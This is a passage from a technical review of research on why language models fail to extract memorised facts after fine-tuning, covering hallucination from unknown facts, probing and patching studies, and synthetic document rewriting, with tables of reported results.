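The theorem's model is far simpler than a real one. It has a single layer, ignores word order, and uses names that have nothing in common with one another. Most importantly, it assumes that only the name in a sentence could identify the subject, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contained other clues. With about 50 templates per attribute and 50,000 people in the tuning set, the formula limits the error rate for a single attribute to about 0.2%, even with one biography per person, but their model got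 98.9% of the employers wrong. Covering the templates is clearly not enough when the text contains such clues.

### How little-known facts teach a generic answer

A model that lacks template coverage would presumably continue a question with the wrong kind of phrase, so a model that gives the wrong name needs another explanation. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that tuning on little-known facts can teach a model to ignore the name in the question and give an answer typical for that type of question.

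Their theoretical model also has one layer. It receives a question as two tokens, a subject $s$ and a question type, and its attention determines how much each contributes to the output. A matrix $W$ stores the facts. The salience of a fact is how strongly the subject alone points to the answer $a$:

$$S = \phi(a)^\top W \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi$ turns a token into a vector. Salience grows as a fact appears more often in pre-training.

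Each tuning step shifts attention towards the token that contributes most to the right answer. For a famous actor, that token is the name, but an obscure actor's name contributes little, and the word "occupation" already suggests "actor". Attention therefore moves to "occupation", the question-type token. Every question about an occupation contains that token, so attention to all the other names falls too. The model may then answer "actor" for a politician, even though it has stored the politician's occupation. This can happen without any change to $W$, and the facts with the lowest salience are the easiest to suppress.

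Ghosal and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B with questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. For tuning, they used only questions whose answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and split them by the subject's popularity. The popular set included a question about Chrysler's country, for example, and the obscure set included one about Edwin Wallock's occupation. The test questions had other answers. The model scored 44.5% after tuning on the popular set and 37.4% after tuning on the obscure set, which also left it attending less to subjects' names. The two sets had the same types of question and the same answers, so these can't explain the gap. Tuning on obscure subjects still helped, since the model scored only 20.1% without tuning.

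On fuller benchmarks, tuning on the better-known half of the questions beat tuning on the other half by about 7 points on MMLU, 6 on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from Wikidata. On MMLU's history questions, Llama-2 scored 61.4% with the better-known half, 55.6% with the lesser-known half and 58.8% with both, so adding the lesser-known questions lowered the score. The gap was larger for unpopular test facts than for the most popular ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if tuning questions simply had to resemble the test questions.

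Xu and Chen found a similar difference with Llama-3.2 1B on questions about capitals. The model scored 26.4% after tuning on places with many Wikipedia page views and 20.9% after tuning on places with few.

### What it costs to learn new facts during tuning

A fact may also be missing from the model altogether. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted the facts in EntityQuestions by how reliably a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family could give them. They used ten few-shot prompts for each question. With each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers in all. This gave four categories:

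- Consistently known (24% of facts): the most probable answer was right with every prompt.
- Sometimes known (23%): it was right with some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- Unknown (36%): all 170 answers were wrong.

They then tuned the model on questions from one category at a time. The table gives percentage accuracy on facts outside the tuning set at the best point in training (usually after five to ten passes) and after 50 passes.

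| Tuning questions | All facts, best point | All facts, 50 passes | Consistently known facts, best point | Consistently known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

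Unknown facts did little damage at first because the model was slow to learn them. In mixed tuning sets, it had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones when its accuracy peaked. Removing the unknown questions made almost no difference at that stage. The harm came later, as the model learned the new answers. If $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the tuning set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, test accuracy is roughly

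$$36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

The harm also spread to question types that were not in the tuning set, but it was less than half as large there.

The best tuning questions were those the model could answer only some of the time. Tuning on these instead of on consistently known facts raised accuracy on other sometimes-known facts from 60.1% to 69.9%. But accuracy on unknown facts never exceeded 3.2% with any tuning set. Tuning mostly made the model more reliable on facts it could already recall with a few-shot prompt. The results don't show whether the remaining facts were absent or stored in an inaccessible form.

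Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found much the same with five Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, using a single pass over the tuning questions. Accuracy peaked at 240 questions. Llama-3 8B scored 8.9 points lower after tuning on 1,920 questions about facts it had never got right beforehand than after tuning on 240 of them. The paper's headline 14% drop compares different kinds of tuning data as well as different amounts. At 1,920 questions, tuning again worked best with facts the model partly knew. The model averaged 57.5% after tuning on facts it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, compared with 53.9% for the best-known facts and 45.5% for those it had never got right.

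### Correct answers that conflict with the model's own

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, separated the truth of the tuning answers from their agreement with the answers the model gave to few-shot prompts before tuning. They used multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law, with Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama-2.

Tuning a model on questions it already answered correctly led to scores an average of 11 to 15 points higher, depending on the test, than tuning it on correct answers to questions it got wrong. Surprisingly, when Ren and colleagues replaced the correct answers to those missed questions with the model's own wrong ones, scores rose by an average of 5 to 10 points. When the model was tuned on the correct answers to missed questions, adding the relevant knowledge to the prompts also raised average accuracy from 35.6% to 42.8%,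 apparently because the model no longer had to learn the facts.

The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the effect. When a tuning set contains only questions the model gets wrong, the model's first choice is never correct, so it may learn to avoid that choice. Mistral scored 29.4% on MMLU history questions, not far above guessing, after tuning on such a set with the correct answers. It scored 50.1% when the same set was labelled with its own wrong answers instead. In an ordinary tuning set, the model's first choice would sometimes be correct. Mixtures of correct answers and the model's own wrong ones most often did best.

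Wrong answers in the tuning data are not always harmless. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that shuffling the answers among tuning questions of the same type cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy from about 29% to 11%. Unlike the model's own mistakes, shuffled answers contradict facts it knows.

### Newer models and a different cause

The central result holds for newer models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 consistently known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. In the smallest model, accuracy on other consistently known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the tuning set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

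Kaplan and colleagues reach a different explanation from the original experiment, which suggested that unknown facts teach a model the habit of answering without relying on what it knows. To test that idea, they taught the model which countries invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew nothing about either kind, so a general habit of guessing should do equal damage with both. But after 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the names and by no more than 4 with the codes. This is hard to reconcile with a general habit of guessing, and new facts seem instead to interfere mainly with stored facts about similar names. The test covers only one relation, however.

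They also found two ways to prevent most of the loss. Training only the attention layers let the model learn to answer questions while picking up just 1% of the new facts, and it still got 93% of the held-out known facts right. Self-distillation penalises the model for moving away from the output it gave after a first round of training on known facts. This cut the loss to about 2 points while letting the model learn nearly all the new facts.

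The success of attention-only training fits somewhat poorly with Ghosal and colleagues' theory, which places the damage in attention. But half the tuning questions were about well-known facts, and in their theory such questions push attention back towards the names.

### Blocked or overwritten

When a model stops giving an answer it used to give, tuning may have overwritten the fact or blocked access to it. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, tried to recover such answers by changing the prompt. Llama-3.1 8B scored 28.3% on EntityQuestions after tuning on unknown facts and 40.3% after tuning on known ones. With solved examples and short explanations in the prompt, the scores rose to 41.6% and 43.5%. The examples concerned other facts, so most of the missing answers must still have been in the weights. These results may slightly overstate the recovery, because Gong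 and colleagues reported whichever of three prompts worked best for the model tuned on unknown facts. On MMLU, the prompts helped both models but widened the gap between them.

Ye and colleagues took tuned models and restored the pre-tuning values of the weights that had changed most. They could undo up to 90% of the changes without harming accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than 10 points.

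Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to continued pre-training in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on biographies of 2,000 invented people, with each biography reworded between 5 and 50 times. The known facts for tuning were about half of these people, and the test questions were about the other half. The unknown facts were about another 1,000 people whose biographies the model had never seen.

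Dang and colleagues tuned their baseline model only on known facts about four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the test people. A small number of unknown facts did much more harm when the tuning set contained no known facts about the same attribute. The balance of known and unknown facts therefore matters within each type of question as well as across the whole tuning set.

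A further experiment tuned a model on unknown facts first and a small batch of known facts last. When known facts made up 20% of the tuning data, the model answered questions about the test people almost as accurately as one tuned only on known facts. Even when they made up just 5%, putting them last worked much better than shuffling them in with the rest. The final batch was about people other than the test people, and it improved accuracy even on attributes it did not include. This is strong evidence that training on the documents had stored the facts in the weights and that tuning on unknown facts had kept the model from recalling them.

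### Tuning on ordinary instructions

Developers usually tune models on varied requests rather than lists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues tuned the smaller Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The base model answered 82.0% of held-out factual questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 79.5% after standard tuning, but rose to 86.0% when they trained only the attention layers instead. The same instructions made stored facts slightly harder or easier to reach, depending on which weights were trained.

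In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction data instead. They broke the responses in 3,468 conversations into individual claims and asked the base version of Qwen 3 4B several questions about each. They then had another language model remove the claims that the base model could not consistently recall. About 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge remained.

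The model tuned on the edited responses was more accurate but gave less information. When asked for biographies of 500 people, it refused 252 times, compared with 4 times after standard tuning. The refusals were mostly about people for whom the standard model had made things up. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%. Unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

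Gekhman and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they replaced the answers to unknown tuning questions with "I don't know". The model then got 61.8% of the questions it attempted right, but it attempted only 58.7% of them, so it answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, down from 43% before the change. A drop in false answers is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has better access to stored facts.

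Tuning can therefore reduce access to facts as well as increase it, which complicates comparisons between tuned and untuned models. If tuning brings no improvement on new documents, there may have been no hidden facts to unlock, or the tuning data may have blocked access to them. Repeating the comparison with tuning questions that the base model can sometimes answer would help distinguish these explanations.

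## What happens inside the model when extraction fails

When a model gives a wrong answer about a document it has memorised, it may never have connected the fact with the name in the question, or it may have found the fact and then failed to use it. The score is the same in both cases, so several groups have tried to tell them apart by examining the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and by changing those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

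Some answers are marked wrong simply because they are too long or in the wrong format. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, tuned Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on general multiple-choice tests hardly changed. They examined 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the tuned model had not. Length or format was the problem in 77.3% of them, and the tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly when the prompt included four solved examples. The answers in the medical training data included explanations, which is probably why the tuned model became wordy.

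### How a model looks up a fact

All the models discussed here are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the token's representation, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. The representation of the last token in the final layer determines what the model writes next.

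Earlier work on pre-trained models suggests that they complete a prompt such as "The birth city of Anya Briar Forger is" in three steps. The feedforward networks in the early layers add many facts about the person to the representation of the last token of her name. Information about the relation, here "birth city", moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention then uses that information to extract the matching attribute from the name's representation.

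This process can fail in at least two ways. If training tied the city to other words in the biography, the early layers may not add it to the representation of the name, which would affect direct questions. The city may also become available only in a late layer, after the layers that would use it, which would mainly affect questions that need a further step.

### Biographies tied to their context

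Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, looked for the first kind of failure. They repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison with three models that had already been through ordinary pre-training: Llama-3.2 3B, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 4B. They invented 10,000 people and generated one biography of each, always giving the birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type in that order. They trained one copy of each model on the biographies and then on the questions, and another on both shuffled together. As before, they tested the models on the half of the people whose questions had been left out of training.

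Mixed training scored more than 38 points higher than staged training. Both kinds of model could complete at least 88.7% of the facts in the biographies and answered at least 98.1% of the questions they had trained on, so neither poor storage nor an unfamiliar format can explain a gap that large. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, because the staged version of Llama trained on about 321,000 examples and the mixed version on about 338,000 (the number of updates multiplied by the batch size). So pre-training on web text, even though it contains questions and answers, does not prevent the failure that Allen-Zhu and Li found in small models trained from scratch.

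To find out where the staged models went wrong, Zhang and colleagues recorded the representation from which the model was about to produce its answer, which in Llama was at layer 26. They trained a probe to predict the first token of the answer from this representation, using questions about the people in the tuning set. They then applied the same probe to the held-out people in two situations: when the model had read the biography up to the fact, and when it had read only the question. If the probe's accuracy is $A_{\text{bio}}$ in the first situation and $A_{\text{qa}}$ in the second, the inconsistency-induced failure ratio is

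$$\text{IFR} = \frac{A_{\text{bio}} - A_{\text{qa}}}{A_{\text{bio}}}$$

This ratio is roughly the share of readable facts that the model loses when a question replaces the biography. Suppose the probe finds the right job for 90% of people from their biographies. If it finds only 27% from the questions, the ratio is $(90 - 27)/90$, or 70%. If it finds 81%, the ratio is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the actual ratio was high for every attribute in the staged version of Llama and low in the mixed version.

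Zhang and colleagues use the same probe in both situations, so they attribute the difference to the representations and call this causal evidence. It suggests that the problem arises before the model turns a representation into an answer, if the probe uses the representation as the model does. But they did not change any representation to see whether the answer changed. After the biography text, the model is also about to write the fact, so the ratio largely restates that a staged model can complete a biography but can't answer the question. A stronger test would copy the representation from the biography into the question and check whether the model then answers correctly.

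Zhang and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between the two representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For jobs, the cosine was above a chosen threshold for 76% of the held-out people in the mixed model and 20% in the staged model. Answers below the threshold were usually wrong. However, the researchers computed the cosine in a reduced set of dimensions, which they had selected partly to make the two representations differ more when recall failed than when it succeeded. Some of the separation between right and wrong answers therefore results from that selection.

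### What mixed training changes

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and training moves in the opposite direction. For each held-out person, Zhang and colleagues calculated the gradients of the biography loss and the question loss with respect to the representation. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the biography also prepares the model to answer the question.

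In mixed training, the gradients for facts that the model recalled correctly had a similarity of about 0.8 to 1 throughout. In staged training, they diverged sharply while the model was learning the biographies. They moved closer together when the questions began, but their similarity stayed below 0.7. This fits the idea that the questions come too late to change what the model has already stored. But this is again a correlation, and Zhang and colleagues measured it in the same selected dimensions.

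They then looked for individual weights that both the biographies and the questions had changed strongly. The mixed version of Llama had about 470,000 of these shared weights, or 9.3% of the weights that mattered for recall. When the researchers reset them to their pre-trained values and searched for the best set of remaining weights, accuracy was 58.2 points lower. The staged version had about 380,000 shared weights, and its accuracy was 27.6 points lower after the same procedure. The two versions therefore differ more in how much the shared weights contribute than in how many there are. However, the researchers identified these weights from only 20 people, because the calculation takes a lot of computing power, and the staged model may simply have had less recall to lose.

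The most informative experiment varied how much of the biography the model could read. For example, the model received one of these before the probe tried to predict a person's job:

- the name alone;
- the biography without the words that introduce the job;
- the name and those words, as in "Meghan Charles was involved in work as";
- the whole biography up to the job.

Versions that included the words introducing the job did much better than those without them. Given only the name and those words, the mixed model kept 81.6% of the accuracy it had with the whole biography, and the staged model kept 47.8%. The staged model relied on the facts that precede the job in the biography, which agrees with the position probing results in *Physics of Language Models*.

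Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as one of format, with the mixed model representing a fact the same way for statements and questions. But one of their checks suggests that grammatical form matters little. When they replaced the biography with a short statement containing only the name and the relation, the probe was about as accurate as it was with a question. The main problem therefore seems to be losing the rest of the biography.

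That would also help explain why training in two phases sometimes works. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes models that first memorise facts through a "key token" and then learn in a second phase to treat that token as a meaningful prompt. They then generalise to other memorised facts, and generalise better after deeper memorisation. If a model learns a fact with little besides the name and the key token, it has no birth date or university to rely on. Separate phases may be harmful mainly when the documents contain such clues.

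### Facts that a model can state but not use

A model can also answer every direct question correctly and still fail when a question combines two facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models could give only about 4% to 6% of the facts. The models were trained on questions and answers such as "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?" (IGFBP3) and "Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3?" (Mecasermin). The test then asked which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryo.

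After training on 1,000 facts, the models answered 97% to almost 100% of the training questions correctly, but only 5% to 18% of these two-step questions. Since the models had learned the facts as questions, a mismatch between documents and questions can't explain the low scores. But the models scored 77% to 98% on questions that asked what two entities had in common. The answer to such a question was also the answer to the memorised question about each entity, so the models did not have to use one answer to find another.

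Dai and colleagues suspected that the models had the first fact in some layers but not in the layers that combine facts. They tested this with a method they call self-patching:

1. Give the model the two-step question and save the representation of the first entity, here "embryo", at every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at one layer replace the representation of "embryo" with the one saved from another layer.
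3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every combination of layers.

The copied representation comes from the same model and the same question, so the procedure adds no new facts. With the best combination for each question, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%, or 2.2 to 6.2 times the original score. But Dai and colleagues counted a question as solved if any combination produced the right answer. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers and therefore 1,296 combinations, including those that change nothing. Only someone who already knew the answer could pick the right one, so these scores are an upper limit on what moving the representation could achieve.

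The table gives percentage accuracy on the biomedical questions. In the irrelevant patch, the copied representation came from an unrelated question. The step-by-step prompt asked the model to write out two reasoning steps.

| Model | Two-step questions | Step-by-step prompt | Irrelevant patch | Self-patching, best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
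| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

The irrelevant patch raised accuracy by 7 points, so some answers appear just because the researchers disturbed the model and kept the best result. This control probably understates the problem, because it copied each representation only into the layer it came from, which allows 36 attempts in the 3B model instead of 1,296. A comparison of positions is more convincing. In about 500 cases where Qwen2.5 7B had memorised the facts but never answered the two-step question correctly, patching the entity recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% for a random position.

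The best patches usually copied a representation from an early or late layer into a middle one. Dai and colleagues infer that training stores facts wherever this quickly lowers the loss, while the middle layers combine them. Once the model answers the training questions correctly, the loss is close to zero, so little training signal remains to move the facts to where the model needs them. Results from models that later learned to answer a two-step question partly support this. When these models had just memorised the facts, a patch already fully restored the answer in 73% of the Llama runs and 63% of the Qwen runs, although the unpatched models answered correctly in only 12% and 5%.

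Late-to-middle patches might instead work because they give the model more processing in which to combine the facts, even if the fact was never in the wrong place. Copying a late representation into a middle layer sends it through the layers in between a second time. Extra processing cannot explain the success of early-to-middle patches, though, because these skip some of the processing.

Dai and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method, which penalises the model when its representation of the entity in a middle layer differs from the one in a later layer. The method uses no two-step questions in training and no patches in the test. It raised accuracy from 9.6% to 18.7% on Qwen2.5 3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% on Llama-3.2 3B, and also improved both smaller models. These gains are evidence that the location of a fact matters, but they are far below what the best patches achieved.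 Much of the gap could come from the search over layers, or from using the same pair of layers for every question.

### Learning the skill separately from the fact

A model can use a fact to answer a new question only if it stores the fact where its existing retrieval mechanisms can find it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, propose that models develop these mechanisms when they encounter consequences of facts they already know. Suppose a model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the statement that people in his city speak Japanese. It can memorise that statement, or it can learn to recall his city and look up the language, which will also work for people it learns about later.

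They describe three groups of components that work together. Upstream components turn the prompt into a representation of John Doe. Informative components, whose weights changed when the model learned the new fact, supply Tokyo. Downstream components turn Tokyo into Japanese. The fact can be intact in the informative components, but the model still can't use it if the other two groups do not connect with it.

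To test where a model has to store new facts to use them, Feng and colleagues trained OLMo-7B while freezing some of its 32 layers. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model still learned the new facts perfectly, but on questions like the one about John Doe's language it ranked an average of 6.5 wrong options above the right answer. With only the last 8 frozen, the average was 0.1. The results were reversed when the new fact was needed for the second step, as in naming the mayor of the city that contains a given landmark. The average was then 0.5 with the early layers frozen and 6.6 with the late ones frozen. This is stronger evidence than patching that a fact's location determines how the model can use it, because the researchers controlled where the model could store the fact and did not have to search for an intervention that worked.

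They then tested their account of how the machinery forms. They paired each city with an animal, such as Tokyo with the tiger, and taught models invented relations in which "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Some models saw all the facts before their implications, some saw them mixed together, and others saw the implications first. All then learned new "dax" facts about other people. The models that had seen the implications first were much worse at inferring the new "wug" statements, although they had learned their training material equally well. This agrees with the weak result Jiang and colleagues got when all the practice questions came before the practice articles, but not with the advantage they found for putting each film's questions before its article.

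To separate the skill from the facts, Feng and colleagues took a model that had learned the facts, trained it on the implications and recorded how its weights changed. They then added this change to another copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The average number of wrong options ranked above the right implication fell from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the change from a model trained on the implications alone only lowered it to 8.38. The transferred change must therefore have contained a general way of using whatever city the model had stored, along with some memorised implications.

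That is good evidence for one part of the two-stage picture, because later training taught the model to use facts that this training did not supply. It does not guarantee that a model will correctly answer a question about a document. Feng and colleagues' facts were short sentences with no other clues to the answer, unlike the biographies from which Zhang and colleagues' staged models failed to extract facts. The results also depended on the learning rate, and they measured whether the model ranked the right answer above a set of alternatives, which is easier than producing it.

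Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found a similar division between skill and fact. They fine-tuned models on invented films, then ran the pre-trained model, substituting the fine-tuned weights only at certain tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly full accuracy, while using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. The models could add the new fact while processing the name, as in the usual account, or recall it at the end of the prompt even when the early layers had added nothing new to the name.

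In Gemma and Llama, Nief and colleagues divided the second route further. Retrieval could work with attention weights from a model that had trained on similar sentences but could not complete the tested ones. The new fact depended mainly on the feedforward networks in the last layers and on the matrix that passes on attention's output. But the training data mixed articles with questions and answers, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five choices. These results show how successful retrieval can work, but not which part would fail after training on documents alone.

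### Facts that are easy to read before fine-tuning

If the location and form of stored facts matter, a model's representations before fine-tuning should help predict what it can learn afterwards. Mehri and Schütze tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), using 11 models of 2 to 27 billion weights and 70 types of fact, such as which continent a place is in. They replaced each continent with a random animal, so Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then taught each model the animals for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on other places. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

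Beforehand, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original fact from the model's representation of the name. A linear probe only adds up the numbers in a representation using fixed weights, so it succeeds when the information is present in a simple form. Across the 70 types of fact, the probe's accuracy correlated with the model's later success at 0.87 to 0.92 in every model, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The model's ability to state the original fact correlated less strongly with later success, at 0.63 to 0.74. After the researchers accounted for that ability, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the names appear in a large text collection, the probe was still a good predictor, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82.

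The errors also matched the probe's top answers more often than chance. Mehri and Schütze mapped each wrong animal back to the answer it stood for, such as a continent. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled the errors among the names. For the pre-trained model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

So two facts that a model can state equally well may differ in how useful they are for further learning. But the experiment did not change how readable a fact was, and some of the correlation is to be expected because the two measures come from such similar tasks, as with Allen-Zhu and Li's name probes. The models also already had these facts from pre-training. The results make it worth testing separately whether a linear probe, applied after training on new documents but before instruction tuning,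 would predict which of the new facts become extractable.

### Different failures and different remedies

All these experiments suggest that whether a model can use a fact depends on the prompt and on where the fact is stored. Their explanations conflict less than the different terms imply, because the experiments mostly study different tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' staged models, a name and a relation often fail to retrieve a fact. Mixing questions into the training helped, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that varied biographies would too. In Dai and colleagues' models, the name and relation are enough to retrieve the fact, but the answer does not reach the computation for the next step. These models already answer direct questions almost perfectly, so more practice on such questions would do little.

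Researchers often can't use internal measurements alone to distinguish a hidden fact from one the model can produce only in certain contexts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that what looks like hidden knowledge may be a fact the model recalls when a query resembles the training conditions, but less easily as the query departs from them. This explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' staged models well. A probe can detect a person's job after the model has processed most of the biography, but that doesn't mean it could do so when the model has seen only a question.

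A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. An unsuccessful one may have been applied in the wrong place, since Nief and colleagues' models could sometimes recall a fact at the last token without having added it to the representation of the name. Patching does test whether a change affects the answer, but Nief and colleagues point out that it overwrites the output of earlier layers. A patch's effect may therefore come partly from what it removed. A patch that produces the right answer shows that the altered model can retrieve the fact, but not why the original model couldn't.

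## Rewriting the documents so that facts can be extracted

Most real documents state a fact once, in one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could rarely extract facts they had learned that way, but they could when each person had several varied biographies. If large pre-trained models behave the same way, the problem is how the documents present facts, and developers can fix it before continued pre-training by having a language model rewrite each document many times and using the rewritten text. If a base model trained this way can answer questions without any instruction tuning, then instruction tuning is not necessary for the facts to surface.

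### From 265 articles to 455 million tokens

Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tested this on 265 articles and short books from the QuALITY collection, totaling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model first lists the people, things and ideas in an article, which are called entities. For "Defining Decay Down", an article about American dentistry, the list includes fluoride, enamel and checkups. The model is then given the article with two or three of these entities and describes how they are related in the article.

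The number of possible requests grows quickly with the number of entities listed. An article with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triplets, and each combination can be used to request a different text. GPT-4 wrote about every pair and some of the triplets, producing 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the original text.

Yang and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3 8B on this text for two passes, mixed with some ordinary web text to limit forgetting. They then asked it 4,609 four-option questions, each naming the article and its author. The prompt contained five solved examples but no article. The researchers discarded any response that did not pick one of the four options, so the base model's unfamiliarity with the format did little to lower its score. The table gives percentage accuracy.

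| Training text for Llama-3 8B | No article in prompt | Retrieved passages in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| Original articles | 38.2 | – |
| EntiGraph text | 56.2 | 62.6 |

Training on the original articles did not help, but training on the EntiGraph text added 16.7 points, which is 80% of what retrieval added to the untrained model.

Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of synthetic text. Yang and colleagues fitted this curve to their results, where $x$ is the number of synthetic tokens in millions and $y$ is percentage accuracy:

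$$y(x) = 64.5 - 13.8 \cdot 0.9989^x - 8.5 \cdot 0.896^x - 3.9 \cdot 0.055^x$$

The curve gives about 43% at 1 million tokens, 48% at 10 million, 52% at 100 million and 56% at 455 million. Each tenfold increase adds 4 or 5 points. The curve levels off at 64.5%, but only far beyond the range the researchers measured.

### More text, new wording or new content

The comparison with the original articles is uneven. The EntiGraph model processed about 910 million tokens of synthetic text, while the model trained on the articles made four passes over 1.3 million tokens. Yang and colleagues chose four passes because that worked best on a separate set of questions, but Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment used hundreds, so the model trained on the articles may never have stored most of the facts.

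Paraphrases make a better comparison. GPT-4 rephrased the articles repeatedly using three fixed prompts, producing 38 million tokens. Accuracy rose much more slowly with the paraphrases than with EntiGraph text. Wording is unlikely to be the reason, because both kinds of text reused about as little of the original wording. Only 0.5% of the eight-token sequences in the paraphrases also appeared in the source, compared with 0.2% for EntiGraph.

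The two kinds of text do differ in content. A paraphrase repeats what an article says, whereas a text about two entities may spell out a connection that the article leaves to the reader. Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this. It treats knowledge as a set of links between entities and assumes that a language model learns only the links it reads. If the documents link A with B and B with C, a model trained on them does not know how A relates to C. Each synthetic text picks two entities at random, follows the shortest chain of known links between them, and states how the starting entity relates to every entity along the way. After $t$ texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

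$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1 - a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share that the documents state directly, and $C$ sets how much the synthetic texts can eventually add. $a_k$ is the chance that a single text states a particular link, which varies because some links lie on many chains and others on few, and $\mu(k)$ is the share of links with chance $a_k$. Common links appear early and rare ones late, which would explain why progress slows.

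If this account is right, part of the gain has little to do with access to stored facts, because the generator has already drawn the conclusions and the trained model memorises them. The limit would still lie in the original documents, which lacked some of the statements needed to answer the questions and expressed the others with too little variety.

GPT-4 might also have passed on its own knowledge. Without the articles, it answered 51.3% of the questions correctly, well above Llama's 39.5%. To test this, Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B Instruct write the text instead, a model about as capable as the one they were training. Accuracy was lower throughout than with GPT-4's text but rose at the same rate, and after 334 million tokens the trained model did better than GPT-4 without the articles. A generator of that size is very unlikely to have known enough to explain this result, so most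 of the gain must come from the articles. The lower scores suggest, though, that a more capable model writes more useful text.

### Before and after instruction tuning

All these scores come from a base model before any instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues then tuned their models on 250 million tokens of general conversations. After tuning, they assessed summaries and published some example answers, but they did not report accuracy on the 4,609 questions, so the interaction effect cannot be calculated.

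The summaries still give some useful evidence that tuning did not make up for training on the original articles instead of EntiGraph text. Both models had the same tuning and received only an article's title and author, and GPT-4 checked each claim in their summaries against the article. When asked for a longer summary, the model trained on the original articles mostly added false claims, while the model trained on EntiGraph text added more of the article's main points and only a few more errors.

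The rise from 39.5% to 56.2% is good evidence that a base model can use much of what it learns from suitable text. However, the questions were multiple choice, so the model only had to recognise the right answer. Also, instruct models wrote the synthetic text, so the base model may have picked up some of their question-answering habits.

### Seven fixed prompts

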